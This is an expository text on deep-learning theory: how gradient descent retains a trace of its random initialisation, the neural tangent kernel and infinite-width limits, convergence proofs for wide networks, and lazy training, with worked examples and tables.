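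Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, studied how the volumes change as the dataset grows. They trained networks on different fractions of several datasets, then measured each network's volume using the loss on the smallest fraction. Each measurement used 500 random directions and counted a network as fitting while its training loss stayed below 0.1, or below 0.01 on an arithmetic task.

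Networks trained on extra, wrongly labelled examples had much smaller volumes, even when the wrong examples amounted to only about 3% of the original data. This supports the volume hypothesis, as earlier tests did. Networks trained on more correctly labelled data classified new images better, but also had smaller volumes than those trained on the small fraction alone. Good solutions therefore exist for the small dataset, but they occupy too little volume for training on that dataset to find them. Adding data shrinks almost all the volumes, but it shrinks those of poor solutions faster, until the good solutions have the largest volumes left.

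This result counts against the common claim that flatter minima give better predictions, since the flattest minima here were among the worst. The volume hypothesis also had exceptions. On a toy two-dimensional classification task and on the arithmetic task, training sometimes found minima with smaller volumes than those from larger datasets. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small minima of the same kind may together take up more volume than a few large ones, but their method can't check this because it measures one minimum at a time. Their estimator also depends heavily on the longest of the 500 distances.

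All of these comparisons are between the distribution of functions that many seeds give and the distribution that random weights give. The two distributions can match closely even though each result depends on its own starting point. When the initialisation is the only source of randomness, $\theta_0$ alone determines where on the surface a run ends. Gradient descent also tends to stop at a solution near its start, and any calculation of how much predictions vary across seeds has to take this into account.

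## Why gradient descent keeps a trace of its starting point: linear models and the neural tangent kernel, 2018

A model with two weights and one training example can show where gradient descent stops. Its output is $f(x)=\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$, the training input is $(1,1)$ and the target is 2. Any two weights that sum to 2 fit perfectly, so the zero-loss set is a line, matching Cooper's dimension count of $p-n=1$.

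The loss is $\tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)^2$ and its gradient is $(\theta_1+\theta_2-2)\cdot(1,1)$, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from $(0,0)$, they rise together to $(1,1)$. Starting from $(3,0)$, their sum is 1 too high, so each falls by a half and training ends at $(2.5,-0.5)$. With a learning rate of 0.25, the weights pass through $(2.75,-0.25)$ and $(2.625,-0.375)$, and the error halves at each step.

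| Test input | Prediction after starting from (0, 0) | Prediction after starting from (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the training input | 2 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 3 |

Training never changes the difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$, because each step changes both weights by the same amount. The prediction at the input $(1,-1)$ is that difference, so the trained model gives the same output there as the untrained one. The input $(1,0)$ is the average of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, so its prediction depends partly on the data and partly on the initial weights.

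### The nearest-solution rule

The same thing happens in any linear model $f(x)=x\cdot\theta$ with more weights than examples. Let $X$ be the $n\times p$ matrix with one training input per row, and suppose that the rows are linearly independent. Gradient descent on the squared loss takes the steps

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta X^\top(X\theta_t-Y).$$

Four short arguments show where it ends:

1. $X^\top$ times any vector is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so every step lies in their span. Split $\theta_0$ into a part inside the span and a part perpendicular to it. Training never changes the perpendicular part.
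2. The vector of errors $r_t=X\theta_t-Y$ obeys $r_{t+1}=(I-\eta XX^\top)r_t$. If $\eta$ is small enough, the errors shrink to zero, so the end point fits the data.
3. The end point therefore has the form $\theta_0+X^\top c$ for some vector $c$, and it fits only if $XX^\top c=Y-X\theta_0$. Solving for $c$ gives
$$\theta_\infty=\theta_0+X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}(Y-X\theta_0).$$
4. Any other perfect fit is $\theta_\infty+d$ with $Xd=0$. The vector $d$ is perpendicular to every training input, and so to $\theta_\infty-\theta_0$. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from $\theta_0$ to this other fit is $|\theta_\infty-\theta_0|^2+|d|^2$, which is larger.

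Gradient descent thus ends at the perfect fit nearest to its start. For the start $(3,0)$, the formula gives $(3,0)+(1,1)\cdot\tfrac12\cdot(2-3)=(2.5,-0.5)$, as before.

Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) set out this argument in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. They showed that it also holds when each step uses a random subset of the examples, and for momentum when training starts from zero. The step size makes no difference as long as training converges. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) describes the unchanged part as the component of the random start that the data do not "see". Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, add that training takes a nearly direct route. The total length of the steps is at most a fixed multiple of the distance from start to finish, and the multiple depends only on $X$.

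The rule applies only to losses with a finite minimum. Cross-entropy, called the logistic loss when there are two classes, has none, so the weights grow forever. Gunasekar and colleagues recount an earlier result that, for linear classifiers on separable data, the *direction* of the weights converges to that of the separating boundary with the widest margin, whatever the starting point. Convergence can be very slow. Suppose the two-weight model starts from $(3,0)$ and has to assign $(1,1)$ to the positive class. After a million steps at a learning rate of 1, its weights are about $(8.75, 5.75)$, although the limiting direction has both weights equal. Their difference is still 3, so the output at $(1,-1)$ has not changed.

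### Solutions that do not depend on the start

If training starts from zero, the nearest perfect fit is the one with the smallest weights,

$$\theta_\infty=X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}Y .$$

This formula contains no random numbers. Its solution is canonical, meaning that the data and the architecture alone determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, proves the result for gradient flow, which is gradient descent in the limit of infinitely small steps. Researchers often call this the minimum-norm bias of gradient descent, and *Direction Matters* (2020) points out that the name comes from the habit of starting at zero. In general, gradient descent is biased towards its starting point. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes that it can reach any perfect fit from a suitable starting point.

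Starting from zero removes the randomness, but the solution still depends on the optimiser and on how the weights are parameterised. For the training input $(1,2)$ with target 1, gradient descent from zero ends at $(0.2,0.4)$. The optimiser Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. With a single example, this makes both weights move equally, so Adam ends at about $(0.33,0.33)$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives that if each weight is written as the square of another number, and gradient flow runs on those numbers from a tiny start, the weights approach the non-negative fit with the smallest sum, which here is $(0,0.5)$.

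Weight decay, a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}|\theta|^2$ added to the loss, leads to the same solution from any start, but only if training goes on long enough. In the model with input $(1,1)$ and target 2, the penalised loss has a single minimum, where both weights equal $2/(2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda=0.01$ that is 0.995, so the output falls slightly short of the target. The difference $\theta_1-\theta_2$, which plain gradient descent does not change, shrinks by a factor $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. If $t$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, about $e^{-\lambda t}$ of the difference remains. A starting difference of 3 falls to 1.10 when $\lambda t=1$ and to 0.02 when $\lambda t=5$.

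In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) found that the influence of the starting weights fades on a similar timescale in image classifiers. They scaled a nine-layer network's random starting weights up or down, trained it on CIFAR-10, and averaged test accuracy over ten seeds at each scale. With a low learning rate, batches of 128 images and no weight decay, test accuracy was 85.0% from the smallest starting weights and 58.6% from the largest, though training accuracy was above 99.5% for both. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly narrowed the gap. With a higher learning rate and weight decay, the gap was still 17.4 percentage points when $\lambda t$ was about 0.94, but less than one point when it was about 4.7. In a linear model, 39% and 0.9% of the starting component would remain at those two values.

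A well-tuned standard recipe with momentum, weight decay and augmentation closed the accuracy gap. Adam without weight decay cut it to 4.3 points, so weight decay is not the only thing that reduces the effect of the initial scale. But Das and colleagues measured average accuracy, which can be stable even when predictions on individual inputs differ, as they did in Jordan's runs.

For an ordinary network, neither starting at zero nor adding weight decay leads to a canonical solution. Starting at zero fails because of the symmetry between hidden units. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the weights never leave zero, because the input weights get no gradient when the output weights are zero, and the output weights get none when the hidden units output zero. Weight decay fails because the penalised loss still has more than one minimum. Reordering the hidden units at one minimum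 gives another that computes the same function, and there may also be minima that compute different functions. The random start can still decide which one training reaches.

### A network as a linear model in its weights

A network's output is not linear in its weights, but close to the start it is nearly so. The first-order Taylor expansion around $\theta_0$ is

$$f(x;\theta)\;\approx\; f_0(x)+\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

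The right-hand side is the linearised network, which is linear in the weights but not in the input $x$, since $f_0$ and the gradient can be nonlinear in $x$. Lee, Xiao and colleagues worked out its training in full in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019).

The nearest-solution rule carries over with two substitutions. The vector $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)$, which has $p$ entries, takes the place of the input. The target becomes $Y-f_0(X)$, because the weight changes only have to make up what the untrained network gets wrong. Let $J$ be the matrix whose rows are these gradients at the training inputs. Gradient descent on the linearised network then ends at

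$$\theta_\infty=\theta_0+J^\top(JJ^\top)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

For a real network the rule is only approximate. An example is $f(x)=aux$, a network with one input weight $u$, one output weight $a$ and no activation function. It starts from $a=2$, $u=0$ and is trained on the input 1 with target 1, so every pair with $au=1$ fits.

| Point | $a$ | $u$ | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
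| End of gradient flow on the linearised network | 2 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| End of gradient flow on the network itself | 2.058 | 0.486 | 0.489 |
| Nearest perfect fit | 2.107 | 0.475 | 0.487 |

Gradient flow on the network itself preserves $a^2-u^2$, as Das and colleagues note, and this conserved quantity replaces the fixed component of a linear model. The path curves and ends near the fit closest to the start, but not exactly at it. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved a similar result for nonlinear models in general. If the Jacobian $J$ stays well-conditioned and changes slowly around the start, the distance from the start to the end point is at most a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest perfect fit.

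Here all three points compute the same function, $f(x)=x$, because a single training example determines it. The starting point therefore affects the final weights but not the predictions. To find any effect on predictions, we have to track the outputs during training instead of the weights.

### The neural tangent kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, did this with a function of two inputs that they named the neural tangent kernel (NTK):

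$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x';\theta).$$

It measures how far a training step on $x'$ changes the prediction at $x$. Under gradient flow on the squared loss, the weights move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big),$$

where time $t$ stands for the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. By the chain rule, the prediction at any input changes at the rate $\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot d\theta/dt$. Substituting the line above gives

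$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\,\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big).$$

This equation is exact for any network if one computes $\Theta$ from the current weights. Each training example changes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its remaining error and to the kernel between the two inputs. In the two-weight model, $\Theta(x,x')$ is $x\cdot x'$. It is zero between $(1,-1)$ and the training input $(1,1)$, so training never changes the prediction at $(1,-1)$.

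For a real network the equation is hard to solve because $\Theta$ changes as the weights change. In the linearised network the gradients stay at their starting values, so $\Theta$ is constant and the solution takes two steps:

1. Apply the equation at the training inputs themselves. Write $\Theta(X,X)=JJ^\top$ for the $n\times n$ table of kernel values between them. The errors obey $\frac{d}{dt}(f(X)-Y)=-\Theta(X,X)(f(X)-Y)$, so $f_t(X)-Y=e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\,(f_0(X)-Y)$.
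2. Put these errors into the equation for a general $x$ and add up the changes from time 0 to time $t$. Writing $\Theta(x,X)$ for the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs,
$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta(X,X)t}\big)\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

If $\Theta(X,X)$ has an inverse, the exponential vanishes as $t$ grows, and the fully trained linearised network computes

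$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(X)\big).$$

The rightmost factor, $Y-f_0(X)$, lists the untrained network's errors on the training examples. Multiplying by $\Theta(X,X)^{-1}$ turns these errors into the total push that each example has to supply, given that a push from one example also moves the predictions for the others. The row $\Theta(x,X)$ gives the effect of each push at the new input. Training adds the resulting correction to $f_0(x)$, the network's output at that input before training.

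Jacot and colleagues arranged the same formula to separate the data from the start:

$$f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}Y+\Big[f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X)\Big].$$

The part with $Y$ is kernel regression, an older method that predicts the output at $x$ as a weighted sum of the training targets, with weights computed from a kernel. It is also the function that training would give if the untrained network output zero everywhere. The bracket is the trace of the starting point. It equals the error from using kernel regression to estimate $f_0(x)$ from the values of $f_0$ at the training inputs. This error is zero at a training input, but at an input that has little in common with the training data, almost all of $f_0(x)$ remains after training.

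Stopping training early leaves a larger trace of the starting point. The error shrinks along each eigenvector of $\Theta(X,X)$ at a rate equal to its eigenvalue. On a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues measured 0.0457 for the largest eigenvalue and 0.00108 for the next, so the error along the second eigenvector takes about 42 times as long to shrink by the same factor. Until the error is gone, part of the initial function remains even in the outputs for the training examples.

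### The infinite-width limit

The formula would be of limited use if the kernel itself varied with the seed and drifted during training. The main claim of Jacot and colleagues is that, in the limit of infinite width, it does neither. They proved two theorems about fully connected networks whose weights start as independent standard normal numbers, with each layer's input divided by the square root of the width of the layer before:

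- At the start of training, the kernel converges to a fixed function of the two inputs. The limit depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the starting weights, but not on the particular weights drawn.
- During training the kernel stays at that limit for any fixed length of time, provided that the activation function is smooth and the total push from the errors stays bounded. Squared loss meets the second condition.

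A network with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units shows where the fixed limit comes from. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, give its kernel in closed form. The network is

$$f(x)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\max(u_j\cdot x,\,0),$$

with every $a_j$ and every entry of $u_j$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its gradient with respect to $a_j$ is $\sqrt{2/m}\,\max(u_j\cdot x,0)$. With respect to $u_j$ it is $\sqrt{2/m}\,a_j x$ if the unit is active on $x$ (that is, $u_j\cdot x>0$) and zero otherwise. Multiplying the gradients at $x$ and $x'$ and adding over all the weights gives

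$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac{2}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big[\max(u_j\cdot x,0)\max(u_j\cdot x',0)+a_j^2\,(x\cdot x')\,\mathbf 1_j(x)\,\mathbf 1_j(x')\Big],$$

where $\mathbf 1_j(x)$ is 1 if unit $j$ is active on $x$ and 0 if not. This is an average over $m$ independent units, so by the law of large numbers it settles to its expected value as $m$ grows. At width 100, the value of $\Theta(x,x)$ for an input of length 1 varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of about 0.35 around its mean of 2. At width 10,000 the standard deviation is about 0.035.

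The expected value depends only on the lengths of the inputs and the angle $\varphi$ between them. A random direction $u_j$ is active on both inputs with probability $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$, which settles the part of the sum that comes from the input weights. The part from the output weights is a standard integral. For inputs of length 1, the total is

$$\Theta(x,x')=\frac{1}{\pi}\Big[2(\pi-\varphi)\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi\Big].$$

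With one training example $x_1$ of length 1, the trained prediction at $x$ is $f_0(x)+\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{\Theta(x_1,x_1)}\,(y_1-f_0(x_1))$. The ratio is the change in the prediction at $x$ per unit change in the prediction at $x_1$.

| Angle between $x$ and $x_1$ | $\Theta(x,x_1)$ | Share of the correction that reaches $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2.000 | 100% |
| 45° | 1.286 | 64% |
| 60° | 0.942 | 47% |
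| 90° | 0.318 | 16% |
| 120° | −0.058 | −3% |
| 180° | 0.000 | 0% |

Let the target be 1 and the test input lie at 60° from $x_1$. Suppose that under one seed the untrained network outputs 0.5 at $x_1$ and −0.2 at the test input, and that under another it outputs −0.6 at $x_1$ and 0.3 at the test input. After training, both networks output exactly 1 at $x_1$. At the test input, the first predicts $-0.2+0.47\times0.5\approx0.04$ and the second predicts $0.3+0.47\times1.6\approx1.05$. The kernel is the same for both, so the whole difference comes from $f_0$. If the test input were at 180°, no unit would be active on both inputs, and training would leave the prediction there at its initial value.

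Deeper networks need a recursion. Let $K_\ell(x,x')$ be the covariance, over random starts, of the outputs of an infinitely wide network with $\ell$ layers of weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that

$$\Theta_{\ell+1}(x,x')=\Theta_\ell(x,x')\,\dot K_{\ell+1}(x,x')+K_{\ell+1}(x,x'),$$

where $\dot K_{\ell+1}$ is the average product of the activation function's slopes at the two inputs. The term $K_{\ell+1}$ comes from training the last layer, and the other term from training all the layers before it. A computer can thus find the kernel of an infinitely wide network layer by layer without training anything.

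Jacot and colleagues compared networks with four layers of weights at widths of 500 and 10,000, from ten random starts each. After 200 training steps, the kernel of the narrower networks had grown visibly, while that of the wider ones had hardly changed. These networks used ReLU units, which the second theorem doesn't cover because they aren't smooth, though Jacot and colleagues thought the smoothness condition was probably unnecessary. The proofs also take the widths to infinity one layer at a time, which is simpler than letting them all grow together. Other researchers studied how wide a finite network must be to stay near its start in the same year.

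### Why the kernel stays constant, and when it does not

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, showed that a very wide network becomes nearly linear in its weights because the curvature of its output as a function of those weights falls roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the width, while the gradient keeps its size. Over a fixed distance, the output therefore approaches a linear function of the weights. The common explanation that the weights hardly move is incomplete. Each weight moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$, but the total distance across all the weights does not shrink as the network widens. The outputs must still change from $f_0(X)$ to $Y$, and the gradient has a limited size. Liu and colleagues also pointed out that a kernel is exactly constant only if the model is exactly linear in its weights, so the constant kernel and the linearised network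 are equivalent descriptions.

Liu and colleagues proved that the kernel of even a very wide network changes during training if the network applies a nonlinear function to its final output, and that a single narrow layer between wide ones can have the same effect. For example, passing $f$ through the sigmoid $s$ multiplies the kernel $\Theta(x,x)$ by $s'(f)^2$. If training moves $f(x)$ from 0 to 2, this factor falls to about 18% of its starting value, however wide the network is.

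Classifiers normally end in a nonlinear function, the softmax, which turns outputs into class probabilities. In *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem this poses for the linearisation by treating the softmax as part of the loss, so that the network itself ends in a linear layer. When each training label gives one class a probability of 1, however, the weights still grow without limit and eventually leave the region where the linearisation holds.

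They proved that the constant-kernel picture survives if every class has a positive target probability, as when one smooths the labels slightly. It also survives with ordinary labels if one adds the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}|\theta-\theta_0|^2$, which pulls the weights back to where they began. The trained outputs of an infinitely wide network then satisfy

$$f(x)=f_0(x)+\frac1\beta\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Theta(x,x_i)\big(y_i-\mathrm{softmax}(f(x_i))\big),$$

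where $y_i$ now lists the target probabilities for example $i$. The initial function appears here just as it does under squared loss. This penalty has the opposite effect to ordinary weight decay, which pulls towards zero. In the two-weight model started at $(3,0)$, it leaves the difference between the weights at 3 for every value of $\beta$.

A more basic objection is that a constant kernel rules out much of what people think deep networks do. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, derives the same final formula but complains that nothing that happens inside the network during training affects the result, because the hidden layers keep their representations from random initialisation. If training substantially changes these representations in a practical network, its kernel changes too, and the formula no longer gives the network's predictions.

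## Proofs that very wide networks barely move, 2018 to 2026

The theorems of Jacot and colleagues describe infinitely wide networks trained for a fixed time, whereas real networks have finite width and usually train until the loss is close to zero. In late 2018 several groups proved that a wide enough finite network stays near its starting weights throughout training and still fits every example. Such a network also keeps the trace of its initial function that the linearised formula predicts, so the function it learns still depends on the seed.

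### A circular argument and how to close it

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units,

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\max(u_j\cdot x,\,0).$$

Each output weight $a_j$ is set to $+1$ or $-1$ at random and stays fixed. Training changes only the input weights $u_j$, which start as standard normal numbers. Every input has length 1. The tangent kernel between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is $x\cdot x'$ times the share of units that are active on both. At infinite width that share is again $(\pi-\varphi)/2\pi$ for inputs at an angle $\varphi$. The smallest eigenvalue of this infinite-width kernel on the training inputs, $\lambda_0$, sets the speed of the slowest part of training. Du and colleagues proved that $\lambda_0$ is positive whenever no two training inputs are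 parallel.

The difficulty is that the argument seems to need its own conclusion. The error shrinks fast if the kernel stays near its starting value. The kernel does that if the weights hardly move, and the weights hardly move if the error shrinks fast. Write $E_0=|f_0(X)-Y|$ for the length of the vector of starting errors and $\delta$ for the probability of failure one is willing to accept. The proof runs as follows:

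1. **The kernel starts out right.** If $m$ is at least of order $(n^2/\lambda_0^2)\log(n/\delta)$, the smallest eigenvalue of the network's own kernel at the random start is at least $\tfrac34\lambda_0$, with probability $1-\delta$.
2. **Small movement keeps it there.** The kernel changes only when a unit switches on or off for some training input. If a unit's weights move by at most $R$, it can switch for $x_i$ only if $|u_j\cdot x_i|$ was below $R$ at the start, which has probability at most about $0.8R$. With $R$ equal to a small constant times $\delta\lambda_0/n^2$, so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above $\lambda_0/2$.
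3. **Fast shrinkage bounds the movement.** While the smallest eigenvalue is above $\lambda_0/2$, the squared error at time $t$ is at most $e^{-\lambda_0t}E_0^2$. A unit's weights move at a speed of at most $\sqrt{n/m}$ times the current error. Adding this up over all time gives a total movement of at most $R'=2\sqrt n\,E_0/(\sqrt m\,\lambda_0)$. (The published lemma omits the factor 2, which changes only the constants.)
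4. **The circle closes.** Make $m$ large enough that $R'<R$. Suppose some unit did eventually move a distance $R$, and look at the first moment when this happened. Up to then every unit had stayed within $R$, so the eigenvalue had stayed above $\lambda_0/2$, so no unit can have moved further than $R'$. That is less than $R$, a contradiction, so the moment never comes.

The condition $R'<R$ requires a width of order $n^5E_0^2/(\lambda_0^4\delta^2)$. Since $E_0^2$ is at most of order $n/\delta$ with high probability, a width of order $n^6/(\lambda_0^4\delta^3)$ is enough. The training error then falls exponentially to zero at a rate that does not depend on the width. The same holds for ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of order $\lambda_0/n^2$, and for training both layers at once if the width is larger by a logarithmic factor.

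The factor $\lambda_0^4$ can matter more than $n^6$. With two training inputs at an angle of 60°, $\lambda_0$ is $1/3$. At 10° it is 0.035, and the required width is about 8,000 times larger. The kernel has nearly the same values for two nearly parallel inputs, so if their targets differ, the weights have to move a long way to separate them.

Jacot and colleagues needed a smooth activation function, whereas this proof covers ReLU units and holds for any length of training. Du and colleagues also trained networks of several widths on 1,000 random points with random targets. The wider networks learned faster, fewer of their units switched, and the largest movement of any unit was smaller. All of these networks were far narrower than the theorem requires, because the $n^6$ factor in the required width is $10^{18}$ for 1,000 points.

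### Why tiny changes are enough

A network whose weights barely move can still learn, because the small effects of its units add up. In the network above, each unit's input weights move by about $1/\sqrt m$, and the factor $1/\sqrt m$ in front of the sum reduces the effect on the output to about $1/m$. Gradient descent moves all $m$ units in directions that move the output toward its target, so together they change it by about 1. With 10,000 units, each one's input weights move by about 0.01 and change the output by about 0.0001.

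The units' contributions at the start are much larger, about 0.01 each, but their signs are random, so they add up to about 1 rather than 100. Training adds a small coordinated change to this random sum without removing it, so the initial function remains part of the trained network's output.

The units' small movements do not add up in the kernel as they do in the output. The kernel depends on which units are active, and a movement of 0.01 can switch at most about 0.8% of them for a given input. With a million units, each moves by about 0.001 and at most 0.08% can switch. As the width grows, the change in the kernel shrinks towards zero, while the change in the output stays the same size.

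### Deep networks

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, proved a similar result for ReLU networks of any depth $D$. They assume that every two training inputs, scaled to length 1, are at least some distance $d$ apart. If the width is at least a certain polynomial in $n$, $D$ and $1/d$, gradient descent and SGD both reach a squared loss of $\varepsilon$ from a standard random start. The number of steps is polynomial in the same quantities and grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. In classification, both methods reach 100% training accuracy. The result extends to convolutional networks and to residual networks, in which some connections skip over layers.

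Earlier proofs for deep networks required either infinite width or a width that grows exponentially with depth. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoided this by showing that signals and gradients in a wide ReLU network do not grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer. This let them show that the loss is almost convex in a large enough neighbourhood of the random start, so gradient descent does not get stuck there. The network also behaves like its tangent kernel in this neighbourhood.

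They admit that their polynomials are large and that they did not try to reduce them. They attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the corner in the ReLU function, and expect much better bounds for smooth activations.

### How far gradient descent travels

All of these proofs put the end point near the start. By the result of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi from the previous section, gradient descent travels at most a fixed multiple of the distance to the nearest perfect fit. The singular values of the gradient matrix $J$ measure how strongly the outputs respond to movements of the weights, and they determine this multiple. Suppose that they stay between $\sigma_{\min}$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ near the start. Two bounds follow:

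- Moving the weights by one unit of distance changes the vector of outputs by at most $\sigma_{\max}$. Every perfect fit is therefore at least $E_0/\sigma_{\max}$ away.
- Gradient descent always makes progress at a rate that depends on $\sigma_{\min}$. The total length of its path is at most $4E_0/\sigma_{\min}$.

Gradient descent therefore travels at most $4\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ times the distance to the nearest perfect fit. With smaller steps the factor 4 disappears. The theorem assumes that the bounds on $J$ hold in a ball of radius $4E_0/\sigma_{\min}$ around $\theta_0$, and that inside it $J$ either varies by at most $\sigma_{\min}^2/(2\sigma_{\max})$ or changes smoothly enough. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that a much smaller neighbourhood would not suffice.

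The two-weight network $f(x)=aux$ from the previous section starts with an error of 1. Its gradient has length 2 at the start and 2.16 at the nearest perfect fit. By the first bound, that fit must be at least $1/2.16=0.46$ from the starting weights, and the actual distance is 0.487.

The guarantee is weaker for realistic data. Jacot and colleagues measured the kernel on 512 handwritten digits and found that its largest eigenvalue was about 42 times the second largest. The singular values of $J$ are the square roots of the kernel's eigenvalues, so $\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$ is at least 6.5 for these digits, and the path could in principle be 26 times longer than necessary. Adding examples weakens the guarantee further, because it increases this ratio and because $E_0$ grows roughly as $\sqrt n$.

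A bound on how far the weights move also does not determine which fit gradient descent reaches. Two perfect fits at similar distances from the initial weights can lie in different directions and predict differently. Working out what a network predicts at a new input requires comparing it with its linearisation.

### The network and its linearisation

Lee and colleagues proved that the two agree at every step of training and at new inputs as well. Their theorem is for fully connected networks with hidden layers of equal width $m$ and a smooth activation function, trained on squared loss. It assumes that the infinite-width kernel on the training inputs has a positive smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$. Call the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$. If the learning rate is below

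$$\eta_{\text{critical}}=\frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}},$$

then, with probability as close to 1 as one likes, the following quantities are all at most of order $1/\sqrt m$ throughout training:

- the gap between the outputs of the network and of its linearisation, at any input of length at most 1;
- the distance the weights have moved, divided by $\sqrt m$;
- the change in the tangent kernel on the training inputs.

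The learning-rate condition comes from the linearised network. Each step multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$, the error along the top eigenvector grows with every step. The critical rate is slightly below $2/\lambda_{\max}$.

The proof first shows, by an argument like that of Du and colleagues, that the kernel stays within about $1/\sqrt m$ of its starting value, so the network and its linearisation follow almost the same equation. The small difference between the two equations has only a limited time to build up, because the errors that drive both decay exponentially. If two seeds give different initial functions, the difference between those functions therefore evolves during training almost exactly as the linearised formula predicts, provided the network is wide enough.

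Lee and colleagues also measured how far networks move, using ReLU networks with three hidden layers and varying the width $m$. They trained the networks for 131,072 steps on 128 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Relative to their starting size, the first and last layers of weights changed by about $1/\sqrt m$ and the middle layers by about $1/m$. One would expect this if each layer moves a roughly constant total distance at any width, because a layer's starting size grows as the square root of its number of weights, which is proportional to $m$ in the first and last layers and to $m^2$ in the middle layers. The kernel changed by closer to $1/m$ than to the $1/\sqrt m$ that the theorem allows.

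Lee and colleagues tested the linearisation on a ReLU network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units, trained on 256 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. The network's outputs, a random selection of its individual weights, and its training and test losses all closely followed the curves calculated from the linearisation. The calculation was more accurate with the network's own starting kernel than with the infinite-width one. They explain that the starting kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by about $1/\sqrt m$, but training changes it by only about $1/m$.

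The agreement also held for a residual network with 1,024 channels (the convolutional counterpart of units) per layer, trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images in batches of eight. In further tests, the gap shrank with width and grew with the number of examples. Lee and colleagues suggested from these results that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in this regime.

### Output scale

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this behaviour lazy training and argued that width isn't really its cause. Any smooth model, even a very small one, can be lazy if the scale of its output is large enough.

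Their criterion compares two effects of a small gradient step. The step lowers the loss by some fraction, and it also changes the gradients of the output by some fraction. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the gradients change much. For squared loss this is so when

$$\kappa=|f_0(X)-Y|\;\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}\ll 1,$$

where $Df$ is the matrix of first derivatives of the training outputs with respect to the weights, $D^2f$ collects the second derivatives, and both are taken at $\theta_0$. The first factor is the distance the outputs have to travel, and the second says how quickly the model curves compared with how strongly it responds. A small $\kappa$ is sufficient for lazy training, but Chizat and colleagues note that lazy training can also occur when $\kappa$ is large.

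Now multiply the model's output by a constant $\alpha$ and train $\alpha f$ instead of $f$. The first derivatives appear squared in the denominator, so

$$\kappa_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha}\,|\alpha f_0(X)-Y|\;\frac{\|D^2f\|}{\|Df\|^2}.$$

If the untrained model outputs zero, $\kappa_\alpha$ falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. Otherwise $\alpha f_0$ grows with $\alpha$, and $\kappa_\alpha$ levels off at a positive value. Chizat and colleagues therefore initialised their models to output zero.

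The network $f(x)=aux$ has one hidden unit and outputs zero when it starts at $a=2$, $u=0$. For the input 1 and the target 1, its first derivative in $(a,u)$ has length 2 at the start and its second derivative has size 1, so $\kappa_\alpha=1/(4\alpha)$. Gradient flow on $\alpha aux$ ends at the values below.

| $\alpha$ | $\kappa_\alpha$ | Final $a$ | Final $u$ | Growth of the kernel in training |
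|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.49 | 2.86 | 410% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2.06 | 0.49 | 12% |
| 10 | 0.025 | 2.0006 | 0.050 | 0.125% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 2.000006 | 0.005 | 0.00125% |

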